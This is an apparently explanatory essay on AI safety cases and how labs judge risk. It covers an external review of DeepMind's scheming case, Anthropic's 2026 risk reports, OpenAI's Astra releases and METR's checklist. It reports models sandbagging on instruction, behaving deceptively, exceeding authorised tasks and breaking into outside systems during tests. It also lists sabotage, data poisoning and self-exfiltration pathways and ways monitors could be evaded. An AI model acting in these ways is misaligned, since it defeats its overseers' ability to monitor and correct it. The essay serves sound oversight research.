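| From the goal to attack scenarios | Familiar and novel attacks get separate arguments, and each scenario names an attacker, a method and a target | Which scenarios would be easiest for a model to help with |
| From scenarios to puzzles | Pass marks match the skill levels of different attackers | Whether the puzzles resemble real attacks, and how people at each level would score |
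| From puzzles to test results | Weak testing and deliberate underperformance each need an answer | How hard to try to get the model's best performance, and what would rule out deliberate failure |

For most of the decisions in the last column, they suggest relying on experts, experiments or outside reviewers. They also don't say how much risk is acceptable, which they think someone else has to settle first.

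Developers are supposed to start with the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But tasks that are easy for people are often hard for AI models, and vice versa, so choosing the easiest scenario takes someone who knows how models differ from people.

Whenever the template splits a claim into parts, it includes a side-claim that nothing is missing. The split into familiar and novel attacks covers every attack by definition, but it doesn't help anyone work out what the novel ones would be. Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. They admit that the developer would have strong incentives not to do this.

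Two other side-claims are not true by definition, but the template assumes them without evidence. One is that the choice of puzzles and pass marks covers everything that matters about using puzzles as a stand-in. The other is that weak testing and deliberate underperformance are the main reasons a score might be too low. A developer could therefore fill in every other box and still have a case that depends on these two assumptions.

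Some of the template is already out of date. In 2024, its writers called deliberate underperformance hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. GPT-6 Astra has since done it on instruction. The template still addresses the problem in the right place, but a developer now needs much better evidence to complete that part. The writers suggested training the model on correct solutions, which would make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability, but they noted that poor examples might fail to bring the ability out.

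Experts have often written each safety case from scratch. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this won't work for AI, because models change too quickly and many of the teams involved have never written a safety case. They wanted templates that would work for more than one kind of danger, so they reviewed 112 studies and built a library of reusable claims, arguments and types of evidence. They also wrote four longer patterns for abilities that developers discover only through testing, safety questions with no known right answer, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

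Their review found three common gaps. Developers often claim that a system is no worse than another without establishing that the other one was safe. Many don't say how good their evidence is, for example whether it is recent or independent. At most about 10% of the studies connected the claims to monitoring after release. The new templates have a place for each kind of missing information, and a non-expert could check that none is blank.

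But some of the ready-made arguments are too easy to fill in. In one, the developer states that its system follows its safety framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The conclusion follows logically, but the reviewer needs to know whether the second statement is true, and an inexperienced writer could copy it without noticing the assumption. Another example compares a risk score of 0.18 with a limit of 0.25 and concludes that the system is acceptable. Someone still has to ask how the organisation calculated the score and why it chose that limit.

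### Six people review one safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people were using and monitoring it. DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, which is enough if severe harm requires both.

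*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed that safety case. Each member worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond clarifying the main claim at the start and inviting comments on a draft.

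They used Assurance 2.0, a method that builds on CAE and that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The developer has to answer each doubt, or assess the remaining risk and justify accepting it. Bloomfield also co-authored the review, so the team wasn't neutral about the method.

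**Free reading.** The reviewers first read about the method. Each then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any concerns.

Next they worked through questions about scope and logic that apply to almost any safety case. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. It was also unclear to them whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and whether the "model" included its tools and memory.

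DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm". Another of its papers described severe harms as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues replied that a developer must say what scale of harm its safety case covers. Their thresholds, based on a British government scale and New York's RAISE Act, were more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

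DeepMind's main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, was broader than its argument, which was mostly about harm from scheming. The reviewers also found evidence attached to claims with no argument for why it supported them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template by Goemans and colleagues for the same omission, so a developer that copied the template would repeat it.

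**Risk pathways.** The team then worked out for themselves how the model could cause severe harm. They drew a diagram of the deployed system with 11 components, including its memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself.

They developed four pathways to harm. A misaligned model could weaken the code that would later monitor its successor. Staff could come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understood their own systems. A model could cause harm directly by acting on its own. Finally, an employee could make harm possible by mistake, for instance by running a test with passwords that give broad access and an open internet connection. Stealth and awareness would help the model in this last pathway, but it wouldn't need them. DeepMind could therefore be right about Gemini's abilities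 but wrong about its main claim.

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt a step) at every step, and then criticised each other's work. They listed 20, of which DeepMind had already raised 10. For example, DeepMind had admitted that an AI might act too fast for human overseers, and that it had few human scores for comparison and those were unreliable. One new objection was that the surrounding software could give a model information about its situation that it would otherwise have to work out, so the reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities, not just one.

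DeepMind's central premise was that an AI supervised like its staff would have to be unusually good at hiding what it was doing to cause severe harm, because humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion.

They offered two counterexamples in which a harmful change got past ordinary checks without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

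The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm. It would then have to explain why a saboteur couldn't disguise an attack as the kind of mistake that got past the checks at both companies.

**Weighing the evidence.** The reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false:

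likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. One can multiply the ratios of independent results, so the number of separate tests matters a great deal. DeepMind had 11 tests of awareness, but nine checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each test had a ratio of 2 (an invented figure), 11 independent tests would give a combined ratio of 2¹¹, or 2,048, while three would give 8.

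The team didn't publish any ratios of its own, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The reviewers instead used verbal grades, finding moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the two abilities in these tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. The two people who did this work thought it made them examine the evidence from different angles. They called the outputs "not directly useful" but still recommend trying the exercise if there is time.

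Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, or arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. The first was that the tests couldn't support it, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the models were underperforming deliberately. The second was that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it, even though its own tests had found that models could sway people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The third was that testing a product is never enough, because the company also has to control later changes to the model, protect its testing software from interference, and give someone the power to stop a release.

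The reviewers set a very high standard, which probably no frontier model would meet. They note that safety engineers typically want the probability of a severe failure to be around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate through this kind of testing alone. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't peculiar to DeepMind. The reviewers judged the document as the basis for a deployment decision, but DeepMind may have meant it only as a research sketch, in which case the missing definitions matter less.

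### Did the method find the problems, or did the reviewers?

For most of the findings, the method supplied a question and the reviewers supplied the answer.

| Finding | What the method contributed | What the reviewers contributed |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" had no definition | A request for one | A threshold of their own |
| It was unclear what system the case covered | A request for a description of the system | A diagram of the likely components |
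| Harm through human error needs neither ability | An instruction to work out the dangers independently | Knowledge of how engineers grant access to software |
| Ordinary oversight can fail to prevent severe harm | An instruction to look for counterexamples | Knowledge of CrowdStrike and Knight Capital |
| Eleven tests amounted to about three | A question about how far the results supported the claim | A close reading of what each test measured |
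| The case mixed two kinds of argument | Training in the method | Recognition of the mixture on first reading |

A clerk with the same list of questions could have found the first two problems, because something was plainly missing. In the next three, DeepMind had included something, but it was wrong or weak. No form could have supplied the CrowdStrike outage as an answer. The outage was front-page news, so thinking of it didn't take rare expertise, but someone had to see that it was relevant to a claim about stealth.

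The free reading comes closest to testing what the structure added. Many of the later findings were already visible then, at least when the team combined everyone's notes, and the readers could tell that the case was incomplete. Readers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering spotted more of the problems. The structured stages, which took about six weeks, turned these doubts into specific objections to particular steps and led to work such as the risk pathways and the detailed count of the tests.

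The structure also let some things drop. When the team went back to its first notes, it found four significant points that nobody had developed further:

- DeepMind asked whether the model could scheme, not how inclined it was to do so.
- It treated the ability as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind said that it was making an inability argument, but relied on human oversight.

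Goemans and colleagues define an inability argument as one that a model couldn't do something even without safeguards, and a control argument as one that it couldn't do it with safeguards in place. DeepMind's argument relied on safeguards, so it also needed evidence that they worked.

This comparison has limits. The readers had studied the method the week before, so it influenced their free reading. The team published only the four leftover points, not the full first list, so outsiders can't count what each stage added. No second team spent the same four months reading without a method. The results suggest that reviewers should write down their doubts before they open the template and return to them afterwards.

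### Does arguing for safety make people less critical?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the more basic objection that people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Buhl and colleagues list her among critics who say that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or to review properly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries about the effect on researchers' thinking and would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence.

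The Nimrod's safety case went wrong in much the way Leveson describes. DeepMind's is more complicated, because its writers did look for weaknesses and found half of those on the reviewers' list. The format led them to write down their doubts but not to act on them. They still concluded that the case would hold for the near future, and they didn't explain why the remaining risks were acceptable.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think the trouble lies in how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system, and revise it until the system goes out of use. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI safety cases have mostly been arguments, made at release, that a finished model is safe because its developer can't find a serious problem.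 Nobody would accept that for an aircraft engine, because the case for an engine's safety depends on decisions engineers made throughout its design as well as on tests before release.

For AI, this would mean asking much earlier why a model might know how to make a weapon. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, the knowledge comes from the training data, and the developer can't remove all of it because there is too much data. So the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and has a named person accept the remaining risk. A reviewer could then question each decision instead of only the final test scores.

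They are right that a template for the moment of release leaves most of this out, and DeepMind's reviewers reached a similar conclusion in their third counter-case. But the older practice is harder to apply to AI than they suggest, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas engineers know what they are designing an engine to do. The older practice has also failed badly in its own industries, as it did with the Nimrod.

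Advocates of safety cases reply that other people can challenge an explicit argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, but they think that writing one out helps both developers and outsiders find flaws in a risk assessment. The review supports this view, because if DeepMind had published only its test scores, outsiders would not have known that it was relying on the premise about human employees.

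This works only if someone challenges the case, with enough time and the right attitude. Leveson's remedy is for reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues did so. But their review took three months, and DeepMind's case was meant to cover only the model's immediate successors over about four months, so a review at that pace would finish shortly before the case expired.

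A template also makes it easier to produce a safety case without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the review, points out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. A good case is weaker evidence of that if the writers were rushing to meet a deadline or had an AI model write it. The paper proposes that whoever approves a release should also have to show that they understand the case. They would have to explain it, reason from it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it, and state what they don't understand and whether that matters.

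The same proposal would have developers list the simplifications in their argument and justify treating each one as "true enough" for the decision. For example, a developer that used puzzles to stand in for a power grid would have to justify that substitution. The team drafted questions for decision-makers at a fictional robotics company but hasn't yet tried them on anyone, so nobody knows whether a person could pass by memorising the answers.

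## How do AI companies decide that a model's risk is acceptable?

Even after a company has argued that a model is safe, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all settle part of that decision in advance with capability thresholds, but they leave much of the rest to their own staff. The Google DeepMind entry below is based on the September 2025 version of its framework.

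| Company | What prompts a closer review | Who decides | Main judgment left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that may have reached a capability threshold, or a risk report falling due | Company leaders, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases | Whether the argument for low risk is strong enough |
| OpenAI | A rating of High or Critical for a dangerous ability | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |
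| Google DeepMind | A test score above an "alert threshold", set to give early warning of a dangerous level | An internal governance body | Whether the safety case is adequate |

### How much room a threshold leaves

Even a numerical threshold can leave much to judgment. Under Anthropic's policy, its models can reach the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is that they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI abilities are improving at twice the normal rate and that AI's own contribution to research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

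Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate is a much higher threshold than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

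To apply the rule, staff have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, since nobody can observe that rate. They compare the current rate with the one they would have expected and with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. They then judge whether it is "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the difference, and whether the trend "seems likely" to lead to further acceleration. Two careful people who agree on every measurement could still answer those questions differently.

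Anthropic's earlier rules were firmer about what the company should do. According to GovAI, in the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under a 2025 version, it could deploy a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, or if the model had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. That rule also required judgment, but only about whether a model was near a threshold.

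The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also revises the policy often. It issued versions 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Between its February and August risk reports, it changed the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Frequent revision lets the company fix bad wording, but it also means that the company keeps rewriting rules that apply to itself.

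### When a test stops ruling anything out

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. If a test's hardest task takes a skilled person a day and a model completes it, the test can't show whether the model could also do work that takes a month, because it includes no harder tasks.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests of AI research "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach the same view from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

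Companies could write harder tests, but a task that takes an expert months is expensive to build and check. No set of tasks covers a researcher's whole job, which includes choosing which experiments to run. So Anthropic asked researchers whether the model could replace them.

The survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report had weaknesses beyond its sample size and the wording of its questions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey than in a large one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

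METR agreed in the end because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field. Neither kind of evidence is easy to get for a model that only the company's staff can use. The August report covers one such model, Model 2, which was "heavily used" inside Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

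In August, Anthropic also looked at the overall trend in its models' abilities. A trend based on many tests can stay informative after some of the tests become too easy, but it doesn't show what is causing it. Leaders have to judge the cause themselves and, like the programmers in METR's trial, they can't learn it from daily experience.

### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment risk also rests on judgment, but the August report breaks that judgment into parts that a reader can inspect. The report covers the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It includes models up to 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2.

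Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm:

- A model could do slightly poor work across safety research.
- It could sabotage particular safety projects.
- It could plant hidden flaws in code to help a future misaligned model.
- It could poison a future model's training data.
- It could copy itself out of the company and run independently.
- It could keep running inside the company without permission.
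- It could undermine research at other AI developers.
- It could undermine decisions in major governments.

The total risk then has three parts: misalignment that arises by itself and acts through one of these pathways, misalignment that acts through some other pathway, and misalignment that somebody creates on purpose. Anthropic grades the second and third parts low in its seventh and eighth claims. It divides the first part by type and treats each type roughly as a product:

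risk = likelihood of the misalignment × harm if nobody stops it × chance that nobody stops it

The grades are in words.

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody stops it | Would someone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | Treated as the worst case | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in some situations | Graded together with harm | Low | Likely |

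Describing likelihood in words avoids false precision, but words can't be multiplied. "Very unlikely" might mean one in 20 to one reader and one in 10,000 to another, and a one-in-20 chance of catastrophe would be an enormous risk. Members of the forecasting panels gave exact numbers, but they might have been picturing the events differently.

Verbal ratings also make it hard to see how the evidence adds up. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" in the second row with four arguments, each of which yields only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. To use invented figures, suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance of this kind of misalignment, and each argument would look just as reassuring for 40% of misaligned models. Together, the four arguments lower the chance to about 0.6% if they are independent, but only to about 9% if they would all fail for the same reason.

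### Which parts did anyone measure?

Anthropic has the most direct evidence on known misalignment. Claude models broke into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

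Anthropic can also measure how well parts of its monitoring work, for example by checking how often the monitors catch bad behaviour planted by staff. It argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause harm, and that monitors would catch at least one. If they caught one attempt in five, they would catch at least one of ten attempts 89% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and a model that had worked out how to evade the monitors might get through all ten times.

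Other parts of Anthropic's case rest mostly on opinion. Nobody can measure whether the eight pathways are the only important ones, and Anthropic relies largely on its staff having thought hard and found no others. Its claim about deliberately created misalignment depends partly on a guess that few people would have a motive to create it. Anthropic also draws on experience with older models, assuming that new ones trained in similar ways will behave similarly. That assumption is reasonable when the models differ only slightly, but becomes less so as the differences grow.

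Even the measurements depend on the first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. The claim is not a term in the product above, but it affects nearly every term. Staff have seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but that is good evidence of its absence only if a misaligned model would have failed to conceal it. If the first claim is wrong, the clean results on older models, the alignment tests and the monitoring all lose much of their value. Anthropic lists this limitation first.

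The claim has some support. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) points out that in recent incidents AI systems left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer logs, and thinks current systems are still fairly bad at concealment. But people only know about incidents that left evidence. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the transcripts could also mislead the model that reviewed them.

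Models' written reasoning may also be getting less reliable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights a section on how much the models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure during training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to make it look good. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could already underperform without being noticed when staff asked it to.

As DeepMind's reviewers pointed out, a model doesn't need to hide its actions if nobody is watching. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Its first search had missed those transcripts. The February report therefore rated the risk "very low" without taking into account this break-in, which the model, as far as anyone knows, had made no effort to hide.

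### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk rating has gradually risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In a spring 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the company raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE says Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

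Anthropic deserves credit for changing the grade after an embarrassing discovery. But an outsider can't check whether one step on the scale was enough, because there is no rule for how much four break-ins should change the grade.

METR gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

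METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but not with much of Anthropic's argument for that grade. Under Anthropic's policy, a safety argument can rely heavily on limited capabilities at first, when the risk is merely plausible, but should rely more on monitoring and restrictions as the risk gets harder to rule out. METR's reason for agreeing, the model's limited capabilities, will therefore weaken with each more capable model, and capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

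### One threshold, several readings

METR and Anthropic disagreed more directly about automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

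| Who | When | Had Anthropic reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its risk report | August 2026 | No |
| METR, on the same models | November 2026 | Plausibly, by 15 July |
| Anthropic, in its share-offering document | November 2026 | It "may imminently" do so |
| Cotra, a METR researcher writing personally | November 2026 | Apparently yes |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it without immediate danger.

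The last two rows come from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and concern a later date, when METR had finished a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR's main estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra had not seen the confidential version of METR's study and was applying Anthropic's written rule to the published findings.

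Some of the disagreement is about facts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The result also depends on the baseline. If AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, METR's baseline period was faster than the unassisted pace that Anthropic's rule calls for, so the true multiple would be higher.

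On the July models, though, the two groups nearly agreed on the number but differed about what to do when it was so close to the threshold of two. If the central estimate is 1.97 and the range is as wide as the one METR later gave, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is a little under half. Progress could therefore have doubled, but this doesn't show that it has. Anthropic's rule applies when the company "determines" that progress has doubled, which suggests that doubling must be shown, but an early warning is more useful if it comes when progress may have doubled.

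Anthropic used the second question when it judged how much Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons. Neither approach is unreasonable. An expert on AI research can't settle which to use, because the choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse. The company could write its choice into the rule before it sees the results.

### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company said that it had paused parts of its work on a forthcoming model, Astra, after tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Axios explained that OpenAI did this as a precaution because it couldn't rule out critical abilities. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still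 on course for a wide release, so even the top rating restricts how a company proceeds but doesn't determine whether it goes ahead.

The second decision was about how the model behaved. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

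A threshold for dangerous abilities wouldn't have caught this, because a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. People at OpenAI had to decide how much deception was too much, and they accepted a delay to a planned product. This is evidence that companies don't always use their discretion in favour of release. But outsiders know only what kind of standard the model failed, not where the pass mark was, so they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same standard comfortably, passed it narrowly or was held to a different one.

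### Should the rules be firmer?

The main argument for firm rules is that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model. Delay costs money and may let a competitor get ahead, and the staff who weigh the evidence know this. A promise to pause at a stated test result is most useful when the people involved would prefer not to pause. It also gives employees and outsiders a specific commitment to cite if the company doesn't pause.

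An Anthropic employee who led the work on the 2026 policy argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that companies should have discretion because they have to write such rules before they know the facts. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had written its original policy expecting that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, but there turned out to be a wide range in which it could not make a convincing case that the risk was either low or high.

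In the same essay, the employee credits the old rules with making Anthropic's models much better at resisting weapons-related jailbreaks, because a fixed goal made busy teams cooperate. The security rules had a more mixed effect. Staff disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and focusing on the required measures may have taken effort away from ordinary security work.

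The next level's expected security standard was even harder to meet. The employee saw no way to meet it in time without something close to a pause, possibly for years, and felt that the company's risk assessment was "subject to distortive pressures". People will be tempted to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would halt the business.

That admission supports taking the decision away from the company at least as much as it supports loosening the rule. Without a firm rule, the pressure shifts from the measurement to the conclusion, where outsiders will find it harder to see. Anthropic's policy partly accepts this, suggesting that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

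In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies and investigators to publish much more evidence before anyone fixes a standard. That is a good reason not to set a numerical limit on misalignment yet, but a weaker reason for letting a company decide how to treat a borderline result after seeing it.

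Some safety questions, such as whether a filter is switched on, need no discretion. Anthropic began filtering requests for help with biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, and the August report disclosed the gap. Experts have to decide how good the filters must be, but someone with a list of every place the model runs can check whether they are switched on in each one.

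## What happens when outside reviewers put a checklist to a developer?

Anthropic's staff can look up where their biological filters are running, but outside reviewers usually have to ask. METR, for example, can give a model hard tasks and read its written reasoning, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or whether staff know a technique that gets much better results from it. So METR gives developers an assurance checklist of assumptions that it has to make and mostly can't test. The developer says whether it can confirm each assumption and briefly explains its answer.

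METR first used the checklist in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to the checklist then made METR more confident that the review and the test scores weren't misleading. METR needed both the review and the answers, because reasoning that shows no signs of a problem is weak evidence if training has taught the model to leave those signs out.

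### What METR asks developers to confirm

METR removed some of the checklist's wording from its public report on GPT-5, as METR's Lucas Sato explained in an online comment. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the list it had given Anthropic. The table states five of the assumptions in plain words, with the conclusion each supports.

| The developer confirms that | So METR can more safely conclude that |
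|---|---|
| It didn't train the model in a way that quietly weakens a relevant ability | A low score means the model lacks the ability |
| It didn't penalise the model for reasoning in writing about scheming, cheating or deception | Innocent-looking reasoning is a sign of innocent aims |
| The model doesn't do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next | Complex plans would show up in the written reasoning |
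| Nobody saw the model play dumb during training, and monitoring should have caught it if it had | The test results aren't deliberately low |
| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | METR's scores are close to the model's real limit |

An engineer with the training records could probably settle the second item, but the fourth needs judgment, because someone has to decide whether the monitoring was good enough to catch a model deliberately underperforming. A year later, Anthropic's account of its audit of Mythos 5.1 did not resolve that question.

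Other items on the list concern only what the developer knows. A company can truthfully confirm that it knows of no reason to distrust the model's reasoning if nobody there has looked for one.

### The answer that changed

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One of the report's main claims was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That claim is weaker if training put pressure on the reasoning, because the model may have learned to keep cheating but stop writing about it.

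In its checklist answers, Anthropic indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't explain how the first answer came about, and nothing in its review suggests that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone.

The correction affected METR's own assessment. Its final review lists as a significant issue the possibility that Opus 4 had learned not to put misaligned aims into words, and so might show very little sign of having them. METR still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the overall risk was very low.

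The checklist ensured that METR raised the subject and had a written answer to question. If METR had stopped there, it would have recorded a reassuring answer that was probably wrong. The correction came when METR followed up about the training pressure, which required someone who knew enough about training to see that "negligible" needed explaining. The follow-up also covered four other subjects: the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, and whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report.

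METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. It asked the company to make its answers visible to employees, and to let METR interview people who hadn't yet seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had managed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

One person can't know about every part of a model's training, so the interview is weak support for the answers. Even a dozen interviews might have missed the mistake about training pressure. Interviews are a good way to find out whether a company's staff believe what it has written, but if the staff shared the mistaken belief, they would have repeated it honestly.

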